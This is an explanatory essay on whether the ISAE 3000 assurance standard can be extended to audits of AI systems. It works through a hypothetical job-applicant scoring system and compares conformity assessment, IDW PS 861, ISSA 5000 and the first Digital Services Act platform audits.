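# Building AI assurance on general assurance standards: what carries over and what is still immature

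## What does a general assurance standard require?

In accounting, assurance is work in which an independent auditor gathers evidence about a subject, measures the subject against criteria and reports a conclusion for other people to rely on. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's accounts. ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains the general rules for most other subjects, including compliance with a law, the working of internal controls and, lately, the behaviour of AI systems. National bodies adopt it with minor local changes, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is one such edition. A single piece of work under the standard is called an assurance engagement.

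Suppose a company sells employers a system that scores job applications. Applicants who reach a cut-off score go on to an interview. The company tells employers that the system is fair, explainable and accurate.

An employer has little reason to rely on that statement alone. The company earns more if employers believe it. It holds the training data, the logs and the test results, and the employer usually sees none of them. It also chose what "fair" means, perhaps after finding out which meaning its system could satisfy. Even an honest company would make the same statement if it had checked only what was easy to check. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, calls this a credibility gap, in which vendors describe their systems as fair or safe but independent parties have no consistent way to weigh the claim against evidence. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells independent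 audits of such claims and so has an interest in the diagnosis, though the diagnosis is hard to dispute.

### Who takes part, and what the auditor examines

ISAE 3000 provides for five roles. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, which in the example is the system's decisions about applicants. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria to those decisions and produces a result, such as a table of selection rates. The engaging party commissions the work and agrees its terms. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users, here employers and perhaps a regulator or the applicants, use the result to help make decisions.

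One organisation can hold several of these roles. The company may own the system, calculate the selection rates and pay the auditor. But the auditor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the company cannot be the only intended user.

Assigning the roles takes some work for a real AI system, as Brown also notes. Selection rates depend on the company's model, the cut-off each employer sets, and who applies. If employers choose the cut-off, the company alone cannot be responsible for the selection rates, and the auditor has to settle who is responsible for what before taking the job.

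The standard also distinguishes a phenomenon from a statement about it. The "underlying subject matter" is the phenomenon, here the system's decisions. The "subject matter information" is the result of applying criteria to it, for example the figure "women passed at 90% of the rate for men". The auditor looks for misstatements, which are differences between the reported result and the one that properly applying the criteria would give, including omissions and honest mistakes. The company must have its own reasonable basis for the figure and cannot use the auditor's report as a substitute for measuring properly.

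### Turning "fair" into a claim that an auditor can check

Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and an auditor may use only suitable ones. ISAE 3000 sets five tests of suitability. Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users decide. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria produce unbiased information, and understandable criteria produce information the users can follow.

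"The system is fair" does badly on nearly all of these, and worst on reliability. One auditor might compare the shares of men and women who pass, while another might compare how often the system rejects men and women who would have done the job well. People call both of these fairness, but the auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. This is why the standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

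Brown offers a version that an auditor could examine: the system produces balanced selection rates across demographic groups, within a defined tolerance, measured against criteria in a named standard. With the blanks filled in for the scoring system, the claim might read:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, among applicants for warehouse jobs at the twelve employers that used version 3.1 of the system with a cut-off score of 60, the impact ratio was at least 0.80 for each sex and for each ethnic group with 200 or more applicants.

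The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 1,500 of 5,000 men (30%) and 1,080 of 4,000 women (27%) reached the cut-off, the impact ratio for women is 27/30, or 0.90. Two auditors who calculate it from the same logs should get the same number.

The new claim is much narrower than the old one, but it can still be challenged as incomplete. It leaves out small groups, older applicants and whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. The company may also have picked the warehouse jobs because the figures for office jobs looked worse. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who reports on one part of a larger subject should consider whether the company has kept more significant parts with less favourable results out of the report.

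"Explainable" and "accurate" need the same treatment. Suitable criteria may not exist for every term, and the standard allows for that. If they exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can report on that aspect alone, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. The auditor can also give separate conclusions on different aspects, at different levels of confidence. So the company might receive an opinion on its impact ratios, a weaker conclusion on accuracy, and no conclusion on explainability.

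Where the criteria come from affects how much work the auditor has to do. Established criteria are those that a law lays down or that a recognised expert body issues after a transparent process. The auditor may presume that they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, provided that those from expert bodies also meet the users' needs. The auditor has to assess suitability from scratch when criteria come from a journal article, from a firm that sells them, or from the parties to an engagement who wrote them for that purpose. For specially developed criteria, ISAE 3000 treats it as desirable that the users or the engaging party acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. Users must have access to the criteria, whatever their source. According to Brown, most criteria for AI systems are still specially developed. In the example, the threshold of 0.80, the minimum of 200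 applicants and the choice of groups would all need justification.

### From acceptance to evidence

Suitable criteria are one of several preconditions that the auditor checks before accepting an engagement. The roles must be workable, the subject must allow consistent measurement, the auditor must expect to get the evidence, and the work must have a rational purpose. A company that mainly wants a well-known auditor's name next to its product raises doubts about whether the purpose is rational. If a precondition is not met and nobody can fix it, the auditor has to decline. If a law requires the work anyway, the report must not cite ISAE 3000.

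The auditor then plans the work, learning enough about the system and the company to see where the claim is most likely to be wrong. In the example, the logs might lack the sex or ethnicity of many applicants, an update might have changed the scores in March, or someone might have dropped an employer with unfavourable results from the data. The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter to an employer (materiality) and how many decisions to examine. Both are harder to decide for AI than for invoices. ISAE 3000 warns against discussing the detailed tests with the company, because this can make them too predictable. The risk is greater for software, since a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system to pass them.

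The standard lists seven kinds of procedure: inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, reperformance, analytical procedures and inquiry. The auditor chooses a combination of them. Most carry over easily to AI. Recalculation means recomputing the impact ratios from the logs. Reperformance could mean running a sample of old applications through version 3.1 and checking that the scores match the recorded ones. Confirmation could mean asking employers directly which applicants they invited, and inquiry means questioning the engineers.

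By the end, the auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which consists of relevance and reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor evidence, so a log of two million decisions is of little use if nobody can show that it is complete. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than by inference, and when it is documented rather than recalled. A match between the log and the employers' own hiring records is therefore much more reliable evidence than an engineer's word that nobody deleted rejected applicants from the log. The auditor must weigh evidence both for and against the claim.

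An auditor without the statistical training for this can bring in an expert, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) amended ISAE 3000 to match new ethical requirements on using external experts. The changes apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to *Narrow Scope Amendments to IAASB Standards*, a notice from WPK, Germany's chamber of public accountants.

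### The four forms of conclusion

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the level of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. This assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only whether anything found suggests a material misstatement.

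For the scoring system, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the engineers, check that the totals add up and compare selection rates between quarters. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also test the company's controls over its logs if planning to rely on those controls, and would probably trace a sample of applicants back to employers' records. Both levels require equally good criteria, and the size of error that matters is the same. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

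Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above the point where the work adds something "clearly more than inconsequential" to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Limited assurance reports on two scoring systems can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Readers can see the difference only in the summary of procedures, which the auditor must include along with a warning that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

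Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor examines the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject and presents the outcome. Together, the two distinctions give four types of engagement, and for the scoring system their conclusions might read as follows.

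| | Attestation: the company measures | Direct: the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the company's statement that every impact ratio was at least 0.80 is, in all material respects, fairly stated." | "We calculated the impact ratios shown below. In our opinion, the system met the 0.80 criterion in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "On the basis of the work summarised above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is materially misstated." | "We calculated the impact ratios shown below, using limited procedures. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the system failed the 0.80 criterion." |

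A direct engagement stays direct even if the company later signs the auditor's figures. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements for attestation engagements, so an auditor in a direct engagement has to adapt and supplement them. This may matter a good deal for AI, where a company may never have measured the property it advertises.

Sometimes the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion. If one ethnic group's ratio is 0.71 and the rest of the statement holds, it may be enough to give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the statement "except for" that group. If errors affect the whole statement, the conclusion is adverse. If half the logs are missing, the auditor may have to disclaim, which means declining to express any conclusion.

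The report must be in writing and identify the criteria, the level of assurance, the parties' responsibilities and the work behind the conclusion. A company can display a badge on its website only if the written report is readily available alongside it. The auditor has no duty to perform further procedures after the date of the report, and a conclusion about a process covers only the period the auditor examined. This is a serious restriction for a product that changes every few weeks, because a report on version 3.1 gives an employer no assurance about version 3.2.

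### Certificates, safety arguments and test results

Like accountants, manufacturers and engineers have general methods for this problem, which they call conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines it as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person or a claim. Testing determines one or more of the object's characteristics according to a set procedure. Certification is a third party's statement that the object meets the requirements, while a declaration is a company's statement that its own product does. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO develops standards but does not issue certificates.

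Under ISO/IEC 17000, if the company hires a consultant to assess the scoring system on its behalf and under its control, the consultant's work still counts as the company's own. After issuing a statement of conformity, certifiers can repeat their checks to keep it valid, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer complies. ISAE 3000 has no comparable routine for keeping an opinion current. The two vocabularies also use some terms differently: in ISO/IEC 17000, "attestation" means issuing the statement of conformity, but for an accountant, an attestation engagement is one in which someone else did the measuring.

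A certificate's value depends on what was certified. Certification of a management system, for instance against ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Brown observes that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

Safety engineers use a different tool, the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. The author divides the main claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence such as a test result or an inspection record. Operators of railways and offshore oil platforms write assurance cases of this kind, called safety cases. For the scoring system, the main claim might be that its use in warehouse hiring does not disadvantage women. The narrower claims would cover the training data, the selection rates, the employers'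 choice of cut-off and the company's monitoring. The method is attractive because the author has to write down why a given test result supports the conclusion, whereas in an ISAE 3000 engagement much of that reasoning stays in the auditor's files. However, the company can write its own assurance case, so somebody independent still has to decide whether the argument holds.

All three traditions depend on tests, and a test is easy to confuse with an opinion about tests. Brown distinguishes testing and evaluation, which people do to the system, from assurance, in which an independent auditor judges the evidence from the testing and gives an opinion. A laboratory that runs 10,000 applications through the scoring system and reports an impact ratio of 0.84 has tested it. The auditor judges whether the applications resembled real ones, whether the laboratory used the right version, and whether 0.84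 supports what the company tells employers. In a direct engagement the same people do both jobs, which makes testing and assurance harder to tell apart.

Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which they carry out checks agreed with the client and report the factual findings, but deliberately give no opinion or conclusion. *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper by the accounting firm EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), warns that AI assessments differ in the same way, with some including an explicit opinion and others only summarising the procedures. An employer therefore cannot tell from the words "independently audited" which kind of assessment the company bought.

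The EY paper sorts AI assessments by what they examine. Governance assessments check whether a company has suitable policies, processes and staff to manage an AI system. Conformity assessments check whether the system complies with laws, standards or other requirements. Performance assessments measure how well the system does its job, including its accuracy and whether it discriminates. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, checking a management system against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity.

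The labels are still useful because laws require different kinds of assessment. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates for categories such as race and sex. According to EY, the assessment under the EU AI Act covers the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The company could have both assessments done on the same scoring system, but only the New York one would focus on what happened to applicants.

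### What the auditor still has to supply

ISAE 3000 can serve for both a compliance statement and a hiring algorithm because it contains nothing specific to either. It acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every circumstance, and it makes the auditor responsible for working out the necessary procedures. It lists seven kinds of procedure and five tests of suitability, but no particular test of bias or criterion for fairness.

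The IAASB has written more detailed standards for some subjects. It wrote a separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, which it has since incorporated into ISSA 5000, a standard for all sustainability assurance. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 remains the standard for engagements outside financial and sustainability information. Assurance of AI systems therefore falls under ISAE 3000.

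IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), as updated in March, contains no project for a comparable standard on assurance about AI systems. The nearest item is a new information-gathering exercise on other specialised engagements, with the digital tagging of company reports as its only named example. The board is publishing guides on AI, but IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes them as help for firms that use AI tools in their own audits.

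The auditor of the scoring system therefore still has many decisions to make. These include which groups to compare, how to defend the tolerance of 0.80, what an explanation must contain, and whether it is meant for the employer or the rejected applicant. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the scores with outcomes, but nobody observes how the applicants the system rejected would have performed. Two competent auditors could follow every paragraph of ISAE 3000, resolve these questions differently, and issue opposite opinions on the same system.

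## Can the general framework be extended to AI, or is a new one needed?

One way to deal with what ISAE 3000 leaves open is to keep the standard and write the missing parts. The other is to design a separate assurance system for AI, which some legislators are already considering. According to Brown, Virginia enacted a law in April 2026 requiring a legislative commission to study a framework for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI models and applications. The commission's report was due by 1 November, and several other states are discussing similar proposals.

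### The case for extension

Brown divides what AI assurance needs into two parts. The first is a set of general rules on who counts as independent, what a report must contain, how much evidence an opinion needs, and how a firm controls the quality of its own work. ISAE 3000 covers most of these, and a companion standard, ISQM 1, covers firms' quality control. The second part is specific to AI: criteria for fairness or safety, guidance on applying ideas such as materiality to systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and auditors who understand both evidence and machine learning. Brown argues that only the second part is missing, and that people who rebuild the first will waste time and may end up with weaker rules.

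Brown's firm sells audits under ISAE 3000 and took part in the lobbying that helped persuade the European Commission to model its audits of online platforms on the standard.

Still, most of the general framework seems to carry over. Machine learning does not change the reasons why an auditor of the scoring system should not own shares in the company, or why the report should state its criteria. Brown's use of the Virginia study is less convincing. The commission must consider matters such as risk metrics and existing technical standards, and Brown says its questions match the structure of ISAE 3000 almost one for one. That shows the questions are the same, but the answers in ISAE 3000 are often general. For example, ISAE 3000 requires a competent auditor, while a state that wants to license verifiers needs a way to tell which applicants are competent.

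*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article by authors from the accounting firm KPMG, illustrates how much carries over by describing an audit of SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that decides on loans. The system calculates a risk score from an applicant's income, expenses, debts and payment record, then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to staff. Rejected applicants receive a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have led to approval, such as earning €500 more a month.

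The audit follows the steps of an ordinary IT audit. The auditor sets the scope and criteria, analyses the risks, draws up a work programme, carries out the tests and reports the findings. For each of three criteria, the KPMG authors pair a check on the lender's controls with a test closer to the system itself:

| Criterion | Check on controls | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Look for formal fairness policies, including rules on training data and records of steps against bias | Compare approval rates across groups, such as men and women |
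| Reliability | Inspect the logs that track error rates and changes in performance | Run old applications again and see whether the scores and decisions match |
| Security | Check access rights and encryption | Inspect 5 to 10 data-handling operations |

An IT auditor would recognise all of these procedures. Their results are harder to interpret. The example compares approval rates for men and women but sets no limit above which the gap is too large. Running old applications again shows that the system gives the same answer twice, which can happen even if the system is badly wrong. The paper suggests adding manual calculations, but nobody can work out an opaque model's score by hand, so these would check only the rules that turn a score into a decision.

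The audit also leaves the counterfactual explanations untested, although they are the part of the system that a rejected applicant sees. A simple test would be to raise the applicant's income by €500, resubmit the application and see whether the system approves it. The example therefore supports Brown's diagnosis, since the procedures exist but the criteria are underdeveloped. Because SmartLoan is fictional, the example cannot show whether such an audit would find a real fault.

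DNV (2026), a Norwegian assurance company with a long history in shipping and energy, also sees no need for an entirely new framework, but it would start from safety engineering. Its approach begins with a model of the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI component, because some risks appear only when the parts interact. For the scoring system, the model would include the employers who set the cut-off, the recruiters who read the scores and the advertisements that determine who applies.

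DNV then divides the system into parts that different organisations can assess. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation of DNV's recommended practice for AI, Hafver (2025) explains that each organisation produces an "assurance module" and that "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. The scoring company's module might support its claim about impact ratios only for cut-offs between 50 and 70. Each employer's module would then have to show that the employer's cut-off stays within that range. This is a practical way to handle shared responsibility, which ISAE 3000 leaves to the auditor.

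Each module contains an assurance case, so DNV's method and ISAE 3000 could work together, with engineers building the case and an independent auditor giving an opinion on it. They fit less well on timing. Hafver uses an engineering standard's definition of assurance as grounds for confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved", whereas an opinion on impact ratios from January to June covers only what has been achieved. DNV considers one-time assurance insufficient for AI and calls for monitoring and fresh evidence throughout a system's life.

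### Systems that change after the audit

Many accountants take a position between Brown's confidence and a call for a new framework. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI, but that it is open to debate how far it is sufficient and what further guidance or standards are needed. Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, told a conference that accountants can reuse a huge amount of what they have built. But he also pointed out, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), that finance has had more than 200 years to develop consistent approaches and that AI is much less settled.

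The most obvious reason to doubt that the general framework can be extended to AI is that auditors developed their methods for things that stay the same, such as a balance sheet on 31 December or a control that works the same way every month. An auditor who finds that a manager approved each of 25 sampled payments can reasonably infer that the manager approved most of the others. But an AI system that scores job applicants may have a new version by the time the auditor's report comes out. People also change how they use the system, as applicants learn which phrases raise their scores and recruiters who once read every application begin to rely on the number. Tests run in June may therefore be weak evidence about decisions made in September.

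Brown replies that an audit depends on the relationship between a claim, evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the subject. This shows that an auditor can give an opinion on the period from January to June, but not that the opinion will be much use to an employer in September.

A better reply is that auditors already deal with changing software by examining the controls over changes. Suppose the company calculates impact ratios for every new version before release and blocks any version below 0.80. If the auditor finds that this control worked throughout the period, an employer has some reason to trust version 3.2, which came out after the report. But that reason is only as strong as the company's test, and a check before release cannot detect a later change in who applies or an employer's decision to raise the cut-off. Detecting those requires monitoring live decisions, as DNV proposes.

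In continuous auditing, an idea from the late 1980s, the auditor reports as the relevant events happen or shortly afterwards. Canadian and American accounting institutes published guidance on it in 1999. Yet the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) acknowledges that the board's standards do not provide for a continuous approach, and gives the issue low priority. The board plans to monitor whether the practice becomes widespread.

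An auditor could approximate ongoing assurance with a series of short engagements, perhaps one opinion a month. The parties would have to work out most of the arrangement themselves, including what happens when the auditor finds a breach between reports. Certifiers already have rules for surveillance and for suspending certificates, and an extended ISAE 3000 could include similar ones. The need for ongoing assurance therefore does not call for a new framework, but Brown's list of gaps (criteria, guidance and skills) should also include rules on how long an opinion remains valid.

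### A strong label on weak work

Brown sees the flexibility of ISAE 3000 as an advantage, because a standard built on principles can handle novel claims and unpredictable systems better than a fixed checklist. But flexibility also makes it easier to do undemanding work under the name of a respected standard. One firm might examine whether every impact ratio for the scoring system was at least 0.80, while another might examine whether the company has a fairness policy and reviews it every quarter. Both could give reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, and in either case the company could truthfully tell employers that an independent auditor had examined its approach to fairness.

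The KPMG article in Compact acknowledges part of the problem. It recommends that auditors adapt criteria to each system, and accepts that this can make audits inconsistent. To address this, it suggests openness about how the auditor chose the criteria, and the use of recognised frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Openness would help, but ISO/IEC 42001 would add little here because it concerns how a company manages AI, which the second firm was already examining.

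The article's advice on reporting could also confuse the levels of assurance. It advises auditors to distinguish in their reports between procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as direct testing, and procedures that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls or documents. Under ISAE 3000, however, the level applies to the conclusion and depends on all the evidence together, and auditors test controls for reasonable assurance too. A reader who took the advice literally might think that one direct test was enough for reasonable assurance.

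ISAE 3000 does restrict what an auditor can do. The criteria must be suitable and available to users, the engagement must have a rational purpose, and the report must describe the work. A company that hires a consultant who follows no standard can advertise an "independent audit" without meeting any of these conditions. Abandoning ISAE 3000 would not get rid of weak audits, and a new framework with equally open criteria would have the same weakness.

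However, these safeguards depend heavily on the auditor's judgement and on people reading the report. A large employer may have someone who can do that, but a rejected applicant probably never sees the report and had no say in the criteria. This is a strong argument for making the standard more specific for AI, either through common criteria or through labels that show how demanding the work was, such as the proposed AI Assurance Levels.

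### What Germany has added

Germany has already extended the general framework to AI. In March 2023 its institute of public auditors, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), issued IDW PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. According to *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024) by Rödl & Partner, an audit firm that offers these audits, reports under the standard are based on ISAE 3000, and the standard sets uniform criteria for examining AI systems. The criteria cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance.

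The audit begins with a written description of the AI system by the company's management, along with a statement about it. The auditor then examines the two together. Under ISAE 3000, this is an attestation engagement. It gives the auditor something definite to test. For example, a company that sells a "fair" scoring system has to write down what the system does, which data it uses and how people supervise it, and the auditor can compare that description with the actual system.

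IDW PS 861 divides an AI system into five components. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) summarises the requirements for each, which make it fairly clear what an auditor of the scoring system would look for.

| Component | What the standard expects | What the auditor might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | An AI strategy, documented responsibilities, a process for correcting weaknesses, and human oversight | Who can stop the system, and what alerts that person |
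| Data | Rules on the source, suitability and documentation of data, and on changes to it | Whether past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| Algorithms and models | Traceable decisions, accuracy that suits the use, attention to fairness, and approval of manual changes | Test results for version 3.1 and the record of who approved it |
| Application | Testing and approval before release, and monitoring in operation | Whether every employer was using the approved version |
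| IT infrastructure | Access controls, protection against malware, backup and recovery | Who could alter scores or delete logs |

IDW PS 861 improves on ISAE 3000 alone because two auditors who follow it will at least examine the same areas, and neither can review only a policy document and ignore the data. Since a national professional body issued the criteria, they also have a better claim to count as established than criteria that one firm wrote for one client.

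The standard adds less on the hardest question. Most of the items in the table concern the company's processes and safeguards. The standard treats fairness as a principle that developers should build into their work, but sets no impact ratio or other measure for it. Accuracy has to suit the specific use, and the company derives the system's objectives from its own strategy, subject to ethical values and the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that the company had defined, tested and documented fairness as it said it had, without knowing whether a different definition would have shown women at a disadvantage. IDW PS 861 shows that a professional body can extend ISAE 3000 to AI without redesigning it. It also suggests that professional bodies will find it easier to agree on what to inspect than on what result is good enough.

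### What sustainability had and AI lacks

Supporters of extending the framework often point out that auditors have done this before, and Brown cites environmental auditing, cybersecurity and sustainability reporting. Sustainability is the most useful precedent, because the IAASB developed it furthest. Auditors first used ISAE 3000 for companies' sustainability reports, along with ISAE 3410, the greenhouse gas standard. The IAASB consulted on a plan for an overarching sustainability standard in January 2023 (ESG Investor, 2023) and issued the standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024.

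The new standard replaces both for sustainability information once it is in force. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025) explains that auditors in a country that has not yet adopted ISSA 5000 may continue to use ISAE 3000 under local rules, but cannot claim to follow the IAASB's standards for that work.

Yet IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) describes the standard as incorporating elements of ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410, as well as basic concepts from the standards for financial audits. The standard keeps limited and reasonable assurance and sets out the requirements for both in one document. Extending the old framework and writing a new one were therefore not entirely separate options. The IAASB let auditors use the general standard, saw where they needed more, and then wrote a specialised version.

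Several conditions made this possible, most importantly agreement on what companies should report. In the EU, companies prepare sustainability statements under official reporting standards, which specify the topics and many of the figures. EFRAG (2026), which advises the European Commission on these standards, announced a study of more than 900 statements that auditors had already examined. The Commission has also published revised reporting standards. The IAASB could therefore write rules for examining a familiar kind of document without deciding what it should contain.

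Law and institutions also helped. EU law obliges many large companies to publish sustainability statements and have them assured. This creates steady work for auditors and a reason to standardise it. Certifiers outside accountancy also do this work, and the International Accreditation Forum, which brings together the bodies that oversee certifiers, has committed to supporting ISSA 5000, according to FM magazine's *IAASB invites feedback on finalised standard amendments*.

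Companies do not publish regular statements about each of their AI systems in a common format. The New York City law on hiring tools prescribes a calculation, but only for one kind of tool in one city. Auditors also lack a large collection of comparable reports from which to learn what usually goes wrong. If the IAASB wrote an AI version of ISSA 5000 today, it would have to leave the criteria open, as ISAE 3000 does, or define fairness and accuracy itself. It never had to set such definitions for carbon emissions.

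ISSA 5000 is also a limited precedent, because it is only now coming into force and nobody knows how well it works at scale. The European Commission is considering additions to the standard and exemptions from parts of it, according to Accountancy Europe's *Joint IESBA and IAASB Stakeholder Survey* (2026), the European profession's response to a consultation. ISSA 5000 may therefore not apply directly in the EU, which suggests that even a subject with agreed reporting rules and legal backing may not get one uniform standard.

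### The IAASB's position

IAASB's website still lists no current project on assurance of AI systems. The list refers to a work plan updated in September 2026. IAASB plans to publish the remaining guides on auditors' own AI tools in stages until July or August 2027.

The board appears to be taking an interest in AI assurance as well. The latest edition of its technology catalogue has a new topic called "potential new or evolving assurance engagements". The IAASB and its sister ethics board, the IESBA, have also sent out a questionnaire to prepare their strategies for 2028 to 2031. The questionnaire lists assurance over AI governance and over emerging technological tools among the kinds of engagement that may become more important.

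The responses so far do not favour a new standard. AUASB's *Joint IESBA and IAASB Stakeholder Survey* (2026), the response of Australia's standard-setter, argues that existing principles and timely guidance can deal with AI, because prescriptive standards take a long time to write and may be out of date by the time they are issued. It also reports fatigue among stakeholders after major new standards on sustainability, fraud and going concern. Accountancy Europe agrees, and maintains that digital transformation is not primarily a matter for standard-setters. Both responses deal with technology in general and say little about assurance opinions on AI systems. Their point about speed is fair, but guidance is not binding, so it would do less than a standard to prevent weak work from being presented as strong assurance.

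The board may also decide that AI assurance is outside its remit. According to a footnote in IAASB's summary work plan, the board is gathering information on other specialised engagements to learn how close they are to general-purpose external reporting, which bears on whether they fall within that remit. A company's annual sustainability report is clearly close to such reporting, while a software vendor's assurance to twelve employers that its scoring system treats women fairly is much further away.

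American auditors work under their own attestation standards, which Brown considers equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000. The board that sets them plans to update the core standards to meet demand in emerging areas of practice, but the example in Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* is again sustainability.

The sustainability standard took almost four years from the consultation in January 2023 to its effective date in December 2026. If the IAASB began work on AI at the start of its next strategy period, in January 2028, and moved at the same pace, a standard would take effect at the end of 2031. Until then, the auditor of the scoring system will probably have to rely on criteria from lawmakers, national bodies such as the IDW, and individual firms.

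## What happened when auditors applied ISAE 3000 to platform algorithms?

The largest test of ISAE 3000 on algorithms so far comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and risks to society. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services, including YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and Wikipedia. The auditors had to judge changing and partly opaque systems against words such as "appropriate" and "effective". Auditors of a system that scores job applicants would face a similar problem, even though that system does something very different.

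### The rules for the audits

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audits work. The auditor must reach a separate conclusion, with reasonable assurance, on each of the service's obligations. The Commission said it chose this level of assurance to ensure the "highest level of rigor and depth".

A conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" still means the service complied. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, and a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. This is stricter than ISAE 3000, under which an auditor can often accept a statement "except for" one problem. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the report must explain why.

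The regulation is less strict about criteria. Auditors are to base them on information from the platform, including the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation), if a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who follows this can criticise a lenient benchmark without reaching a negative conclusion.

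Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance, including evidence about algorithms. They have to test the algorithms themselves only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or consider such tests necessary. Doubts may come from the auditor's own scepticism, outside indications such as Commission guidance, or events during the audit. According to the recitals, however, methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, such as reproducing accuracy figures, running simulations, collecting data automatically from the live service and trying to make the system fail.

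### Nineteen audits

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied all 19 first-round reports, focusing on the duties to publish information about content moderation. EY audited ten of the services: Facebook, Instagram, Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat and five Google services, including YouTube. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI. All the auditors except FTI and Holistic AI used ISAE 3000.

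The table gives Zornetta's count of conclusions for six of the services.

| Service (auditor) | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion: under investigation | No conclusion: other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
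| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulation has no "partly compliant" category. In Zornetta's table, outright breaches make up about 3% of the conclusions across all 19 services, whereas KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports 11% negative conclusions for the same round. Breaches and partly compliant findings together also make up 11% of the conclusions in Zornetta's table, so the auditors had probably recorded many of the partly compliant findings as negative.

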